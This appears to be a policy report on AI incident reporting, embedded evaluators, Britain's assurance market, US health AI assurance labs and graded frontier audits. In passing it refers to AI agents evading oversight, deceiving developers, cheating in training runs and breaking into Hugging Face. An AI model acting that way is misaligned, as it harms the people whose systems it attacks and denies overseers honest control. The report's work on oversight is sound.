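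Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require the most advanced models to be tested before release, but Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) and Sen. Warner's office (2026) describe its incident reporting as voluntary. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports when, for example, a model tries to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a larger draft, the Great American AI Act.

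| Bill | Incident reports | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act | Voluntary | Testing before release |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Within seven days to the Commerce Department, which has 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Within 72 hours | Independent audits, transparency reports and a public register of large developers |

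The FRONTIER Act makes an important improvement on California's law by covering more kinds of incidents that need not cause harm. Three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill. California's law has only one such definition, which covers models that deceive their developers. The break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law missed, would be more likely to qualify under the federal bill, and it would probably also fit Moran's category of evading oversight.

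Another bill is meant for testing models but could also help investigators. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that developers of models with dangerous capabilities would have to give the National Security Agency the model's weights and all the software needed to run it. A replay requires both. If the law also let the government keep each version and use it after an incident, investigators would no longer depend on the developer to preserve a working copy. However, storing the world's most valuable models in one place would carry risks.

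The case against voluntary reporting is that it misses the worst failures. Admitting a small fault can win a company some goodwill, but admitting a serious one may bring lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The company therefore has the strongest reason to stay silent when others most need to know. If the model is unreleased, there may also be no outside users to notice the failure. In September ARI (2026) and many other groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. They added that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for compulsory, independent audits.

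The events of 2026 only partly support the argument for voluntary reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed serious incidents that summer. OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence, since it came from the company's own search of its records. But nobody can count the incidents that companies have not disclosed, so disclosures alone cannot show that voluntary reporting works.

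Compulsory reporting can also fail. Cruise filed a federally required report but left out that its car had dragged a woman along the road. Anthropic did not notice a January incident until August, and a 72-hour deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened that delay. Reporting requirements work much better if someone can examine the records and catch omissions.

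Murdick and Vogel propose mandatory reporting for high-risk incidents and confidential, non-punitive reporting for the rest, as in aviation. This division seems right because companies would have to report the most serious incidents, while engineers could still describe near misses without fear. The system would also need an investigator. The two bills that would create a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board could provide one, but they are separate from the reporting bills, so Congress might pass either kind without the other.

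Congress might also pass none of these proposals. A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Warner in the Senate, as Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Any bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A new law could also reduce reporting. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block models, but would also override state AI laws. If the draft became law and removed California's reporting duty before a federal one began, nobody would have to report in the meantime. ARI and its allies asked the Senate to let states go further than Congress.

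### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and control over the pace of development. The evaluators would be outsiders working inside AI companies before anything goes wrong. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next.

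The embedded evaluators would come from outside the company but have access similar to an employee's. Amodei gave the reason in an earlier essay, from September: Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

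Evaluators already on the premises would avoid several of the obstacles METR met at OpenAI. They would not have to wait for an invitation or work from transcripts the company had selected. They could also look through old training runs, where OpenAI found the early signs of cheating. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, they might have asked why agents were using a message board.

Whether placing evaluators inside a company works depends mainly on the terms of their appointment. If the company picks them, pays them and can dismiss them, they are in much the same position as METR was. They also need a right to publish, which METR lacked when Anthropic redacted the key evidence from its November assessment. A law could let evaluators publish their findings over the company's objection, with exceptions for real secrets. It could also require them to move between companies every year or two,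 since people who work together long enough start to share the same assumptions.

Embedded evaluators would be little help with the cancer patient's call. The vendor and the hospital held the instructions and the record of the queue, and nobody proposes to station an evaluator at every company that resells a model.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), accusing a leading company of asking for rules that would protect its lead. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) also asks who would benefit most from the rules.

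Anthropic does have an interest in a slower pace. As Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, it was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for one. But the charge of self-interest fits a speed limit better than it fits incident reports and embedded evaluators. A speed limit could hold every company roughly where it stands, which suits the leader, while the other two measures expose the leader's failures along with everyone else's. Their cost need not shut out small companies if the requirements apply only to large developers, as the FRONTIER Act's audits would.

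Karpf is also suspicious of Amodei but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and thinks the current race between largely unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes. On this view, Congress should respond to a self-serving proposal by writing a better one.

The administration's approach is open to the same objection as Amodei's. Under the White House accord, six of the companies with most at stake will hire their own auditors, and the government has set no date for the results. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the AI audit industry remains independent of the companies it examines.

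## Britain and American health care: plans for a market of outside assessors

Six AI companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, although nobody has settled what an AI auditor should know, examine or keep. The British government and a coalition of American hospitals and technology companies had already tried to create a supply of outside assessors. Both efforts dealt mostly with checks that a customer buys while a system is working. After a failure, such a check helps an investigator only if the assessor made the company keep logs and has the right to read them later.

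### Britain's market and two forecasts

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counted 524 firms selling AI assurance. They employed about 12,500 people and added roughly £1 billion to the economy. Of these firms, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified businesses, 84 were specialists and 33 were companies that had adopted AI themselves. Because developers were the largest group, far fewer than 524 firms could act as independent assessors.

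The government has published two forecasts of the market's size in 2035:

- £6.53 billion, if it keeps growing about as fast as in the previous five years, even with many of today's obstacles in place;
- £18.8 billion, if Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI.

The market would have to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 by about 18.5% a year to reach the lower forecast and about 30% a year to reach the higher one, assuming both forecasts measure the market in the same way. The higher forecast depends on how much AI British businesses will use, because demand for assurance follows demand for AI. Both forecasts measure the value that the industry adds to the economy, which would include poor checks as well as good ones.

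### What holds assessors back

The higher forecast comes from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which names four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

Buyers cannot easily tell a good assessor from a bad one. Technical standards for AI are still developing, and none of the existing certificates in AI assurance comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Skilled people are also scarce. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law and the client's industry, and firms mostly train their own staff because there is no clear route into the job. Assessors also have few ways to do research with the developers who understand the newest models, which holds back innovation.

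Lack of access to information is the barrier that matters most after a failure. Clients refuse to share material such as training data because it is confidential, or they do not know what an assessor needs and worry about handing over too much. The roadmap's list of what assessors may need includes a system's outputs, how it is monitored and how the company manages changes. The safety officer investigating the cancer patient's call wanted much the same information. But according to the roadmap, client firms may have no established way to capture and store this information, so the records an assessor needs may not exist.

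### Certifying people before firms

The government considered three ways to raise quality. It could certify or register individual assessors, certify the methods they use, or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals and to postpone the other two.

Its main reason was that the market was still too immature to benefit fully from certified methods or accredited firms. Certifying a method could also suggest that experts agree on it when they don't, and certification is slow to change. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the cost has put many firms off. Accrediting firms would be difficult because they sell such different services. Even a regulated professional body would be premature, so the plan begins with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the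 skills the work requires. Professional certification would come later, probably for auditors first.

This order is sensible for a young industry. A code of ethics can forbid an auditor to sign a report without enough evidence, but it does not give the auditor a right to that evidence, and the client can look for a less strict auditor.

In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose moving faster in critical national infrastructure. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for assessing AI there, and UKAS would certify the firms that meet them. Limiting the scheme to one kind of customer would avoid some of the variety that discouraged the government from accreditation. It would also let the state, as a large buyer, require log-keeping in its contracts. (Cavanaugh and Camilleri date the government's higher forecast to 2030, but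 the roadmap gives 2035.)

### Progress by late 2026

The government set up a consortium in June 2026 to carry out the plan. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads it, and the technologist Emma McGuigan chairs it, Computer Weekly reported. Its first-year tasks are the code, the skills framework and a map of the information that developers should give assessors.

The trade association techUK runs the consortium's industry group. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it promises to represent the companies "building, buying and deploying AI". These companies are the assessors' clients, so they are helping to decide how much information they will have to hand over. Their involvement makes the result more practical, but the consortium will need assessors who are willing to argue with them.

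The roadmap also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), it would pay for research, pilot projects and prototypes, focusing on highly capable systems. The first round was due to open in spring 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a September meeting, still describes the fund as about to take applications and the code of ethics as work in progress.

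One part of the fund has started. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement. Crick (2026) explains in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* that a test result means little unless the buyer knows the test conditions, the result's uncertainty and how far it applies elsewhere. An agent that correctly sorts 98% of clearly spoken test calls may do worse with a frightened caller on a bad line. In October, the centre was still asking which problems it should tackle first.

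In October the government gave the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, partly to develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is almost eleven times the innovation fund, which shows where the government's priorities lie. But the institute concentrates on security risks from the most advanced models, so it would examine few hospital telephone systems.

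The institute also relies on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute had no legal power to insist on access, but regained it after 17 days.

So far, the British plan would do little to help someone investigate a failure. The consortium could easily change this by using its map of information to recommend that every assessment contract require the client to keep full logs for a set period, report significant changes to the system, and let the assessor return after an incident.

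### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that does mention incidents. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
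- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The proposal does not yet define an incident or specify who would receive a report, how quickly, or what protection the reporting company would have. A lot depends on the definition. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, fell outside the one in California's law. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

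Burnham's government is more specific about cyberattacks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, including health care, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The rule would not cover an AI agent's own mistakes, such as putting a feverish patient in the wrong queue.

### A plan for health AI laboratories

American health care tried to build a different kind of assessor. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in JAMA, a leading medical journal, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) observed that the United States had no public, nationwide way to evaluate health AI objectively and keep evaluating it once hospitals used it. They proposed that government and private organisations jointly support a network of laboratories to test AI models and report on how well each one performed over time, at different hospitals and with different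 patients.

Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists the other designs that the nine authors weighed: each hospital could test for itself, the government could run the laboratories, or companies could sell the service. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, a post that Halamka co-wrote, notes that small hospitals could not afford their own laboratories and that leaving the testing to large AI developers would be ethically awkward. The JAMA article suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches.

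The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and professional societies, took on the project. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, had co-written the article. He had much larger ambitions for the first year, and in March 2024 he expected about 30 laboratories to open within months and promised public report cards, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* (2024).

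Two more authors were federal officials. Micky Tripathi coordinated the government's policy on health information technology, and Troy Tazbaz worked at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Both joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members. The agency lacked the staff to examine so much new software, so an industry programme appealed to the Biden administration.

### Why the laboratories never opened

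The main objection was that companies would be judging their rivals. CHAI's members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the Mayo Clinic. Large hospitals also develop AI themselves, so a start-up might have to submit its product to a laboratory at a hospital with a competing product. House Republicans wrote that they were troubled by fee-based laboratories "comprised of companies that compete", as quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. Tripathi and Tazbaz had left the board in July 2024, a month after an earlier letter from Republican lawmakers, though Tripathi said he left because of a new government post.

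The objection was fair, but large hospitals also have the patient records needed for a realistic test. One later project uses such records without giving a hospital control of the result. Two medical schools, at Mount Sinai and Morehouse, supply records without patients' names, and a separate company, BeeKeeperAI, runs vendors' heart failure algorithms on them in a secure system.

CHAI also lacked a clear customer. About 80 people from member organisations met in October 2024 and asked who would use the laboratories and who would pay. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that they agreed on one case, in which a developer would pay for a check before seeking federal approval. But many algorithms never need that approval, including some that hospitals build for their own use.

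The plan collapsed in early 2025. Anderson recalled talking to a rich hospital that was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He concluded that hospitals cared more about monitoring a product after they bought it than about testing it beforehand. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* adds that CHAI did not announce the change until June, and even then Anderson described it as a matter of naming.

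Federal officials disowned the idea that October. Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the Food and Drug Administration, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* that they would "not force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* quotes O'Neill as saying that nobody should feel compelled to submit their work for "the analysis of their competitors". Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

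O'Neill and Makary claimed that the previous administration had given CHAI the power to regulate. This was an exaggeration, since CHAI had no legal authority and the health department had said only that it might consider rules to encourage such checks. By Anderson's account, the laboratories had already been defunct for months by then. The political attack probably better explains why nobody has revived a national network than why the first attempt failed.

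They begin their article by asking readers to imagine Boeing in charge of airline safety. The Federal Aviation Administration does let Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft, and that arrangement failed with the 737 MAX when Boeing withheld information from the agency. The comparison supports giving a regulator its own access to the evidence, but the administration did not offer this as a replacement for the laboratories.

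### What survives in health care

Several smaller schemes have replaced the network. BeeKeeperAI's project continues the original idea most directly, and the American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease.

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits American hospitals, launched a voluntary AI certificate in June 2026. The Commission examines how a health care organisation governs, monitors and explains its use of AI, and whether it trains its staff. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not certify any AI product. CHAI wrote the playbooks that help hospitals qualify. In July, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey hospital group, became the first to earn the certificate, according to its *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible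 Use of AI* (2026).

A certified hospital might have noticed sooner that sick people were turning up in the appointments queue, because somebody would have had the job of looking. But the safety officer could not have learned from the certificate which words reached the model that night. A laboratory's report card would have helped narrow down the cause if the laboratory had kept its test calls and a copy of the version it tested. If that version had handled 995 of 1,000 fever calls correctly and the current one only 930, the officer would have good reason to suspect something that changed in between, such as Tuesday's instructions.

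Of the measures that survive, a reporting channel may be the most useful for learning from failures. According to the National Law Review, the Joint Commission encourages hospitals to send reports of AI failures and near misses, without identifying details, to Patient Safety Organizations. A federal law keeps these reports confidential and generally out of court, though it doesn't protect the patient's medical records. An error that a night clerk caught by luck could be reported this way. Analysts could then spot the same fault at several hospitals, but they would still need the vendor's logs to explain it.

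Researchers in the Nordic countries have proposed a version in which rivals do not judge each other. *Misaligned by design* proposes dividing the testing among medicines agencies, the bodies that already assess medical devices, and networks of primary-care researchers. They would both test products and monitor them continuously, in the languages that patients speak. This looks more durable than CHAI's plan because the agencies have a legal mandate that does not depend on members' goodwill. They would still have to find people with the right skills, as Britain has discovered.

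### Four levels of audit for frontier developers

A hospital laboratory can test a telephone agent but cannot examine the company that trained the underlying model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private auditors for companies that train frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm before it is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI.

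The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can see | How far to trust the result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Supports conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best current practice; proposed minimum for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Supports conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
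| AAL-3 | Wider access to systems and processes, with fewer untested assumptions | Higher, but serious deception by the company remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to verify the company's important claims independently | Rules out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

AAL stands for AI Assurance Level. Depending on the level, auditors' access could include the model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. They might read the most sensitive material only on the company's premises, or receive an AI-written summary of it. Such summaries could be biased, because METR's AI readers at OpenAI tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

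The scale is useful because "independently audited" can otherwise mean almost anything. It also shows that no audit available today can rule out that the company has seriously misled the auditor.

Two features of the proposal would help after a failure. A serious incident would trigger a new review, so the auditor could return without an invitation. Findings would also lapse when an important assumption behind them no longer held. If a hospital vendor followed the same rule, rewriting the agent's instructions could cancel the old finding until someone checked the new version. But neither feature would preserve transcripts. A company could pass an AAL-1 audit in March, delete its logs in April and have little to show an auditor who returned in June, unless the audit's terms said what to keep and for how long.

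### Legal protection for verified companies

Audits are expensive and intrusive, so some advocates want to reward companies that accept them. Fathom, a nonprofit with which a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* is affiliated, promotes "independent verification organisations". Under this model, the government chooses the outcomes it wants, then authorises private bodies to set detailed tests and check companies against them. In California, Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies and given certified developers a defence against some injury claims.

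Supporters argue that few companies would volunteer for a demanding inspection without something in return. Judges and juries also know little about AI, so an expert body's standard could give them a better idea of what a careful developer does. Opponents reply that the injured person bears the loss when a verifier makes a mistake. Verifiers that compete for clients may also be lenient with them, and a company with a certificate has less to fear from faults that appear later.

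The effect on patients depends on how strong the protection is. A complete defence could end a patient's case as soon as the company produced its certificate. A weaker form, called a rebuttable presumption, would make the court assume that the company took reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. Proving otherwise can be difficult because the evidence is usually in the company's own logs. The victims of the Tesla crash in Key Largo needed more than five years and a hacker's help to get such evidence. A lawsuit is often the only way an injured person can force a company to disclose anything, so protection that ends lawsuits early would also keep evidence hidden.

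A reasonable bargain would let a verified company keep the presumption only if it had stored the agreed logs and handed them over promptly after an injury. A company certified before release would then have a reason to keep records afterwards.

Brundage and colleagues ask for something narrower: legal protection for researchers and auditors who examine AI systems in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want it to leave no gap in liability. This protection deserves much less suspicion because it covers the people looking for faults.

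### Who pays the assessor

In most of these plans, the company under examination hires and pays the assessor. An assessor that reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Even if the assessor never lies, this pressure can affect which tests it runs, how long it spends on an awkward answer and whether it calls a fault serious. Cruise's law firm, for instance, criticised the company harshly but judged its intentions more gently than prosecutors did.

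Refusing a fee does not remove the dependence. METR took no fee from OpenAI but still relied on the company for access.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they deserve credit for wanting limits on auditors.

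They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. This is probably the best of the remedies in which the client still pays the auditor, because an auditor would risk its whole business by being lenient to one customer. Britain's plan for professional certification could eventually have the same effect on individuals, if the certifying body is willing to revoke their certification.

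Having someone else pay for audits would go further. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when a system they cover causes harm. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. But insurers have less reason to publish what they learn, and may prefer a quiet settlement to a public explanation of what caused the harm. Public money suits investigations better, because published findings are a public good.

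An assessor with no financial tie to the company still has a stake in what an investigation finds. If it approved the telephone agent in March and a patient came to harm in May, it has reason to blame the change made in between rather than a weakness it missed. The assessor could supply its test results, its copy of the approved version and its expertise, much as Boeing assists American air accident investigations, while somebody who had never approved the system decided on the cause.
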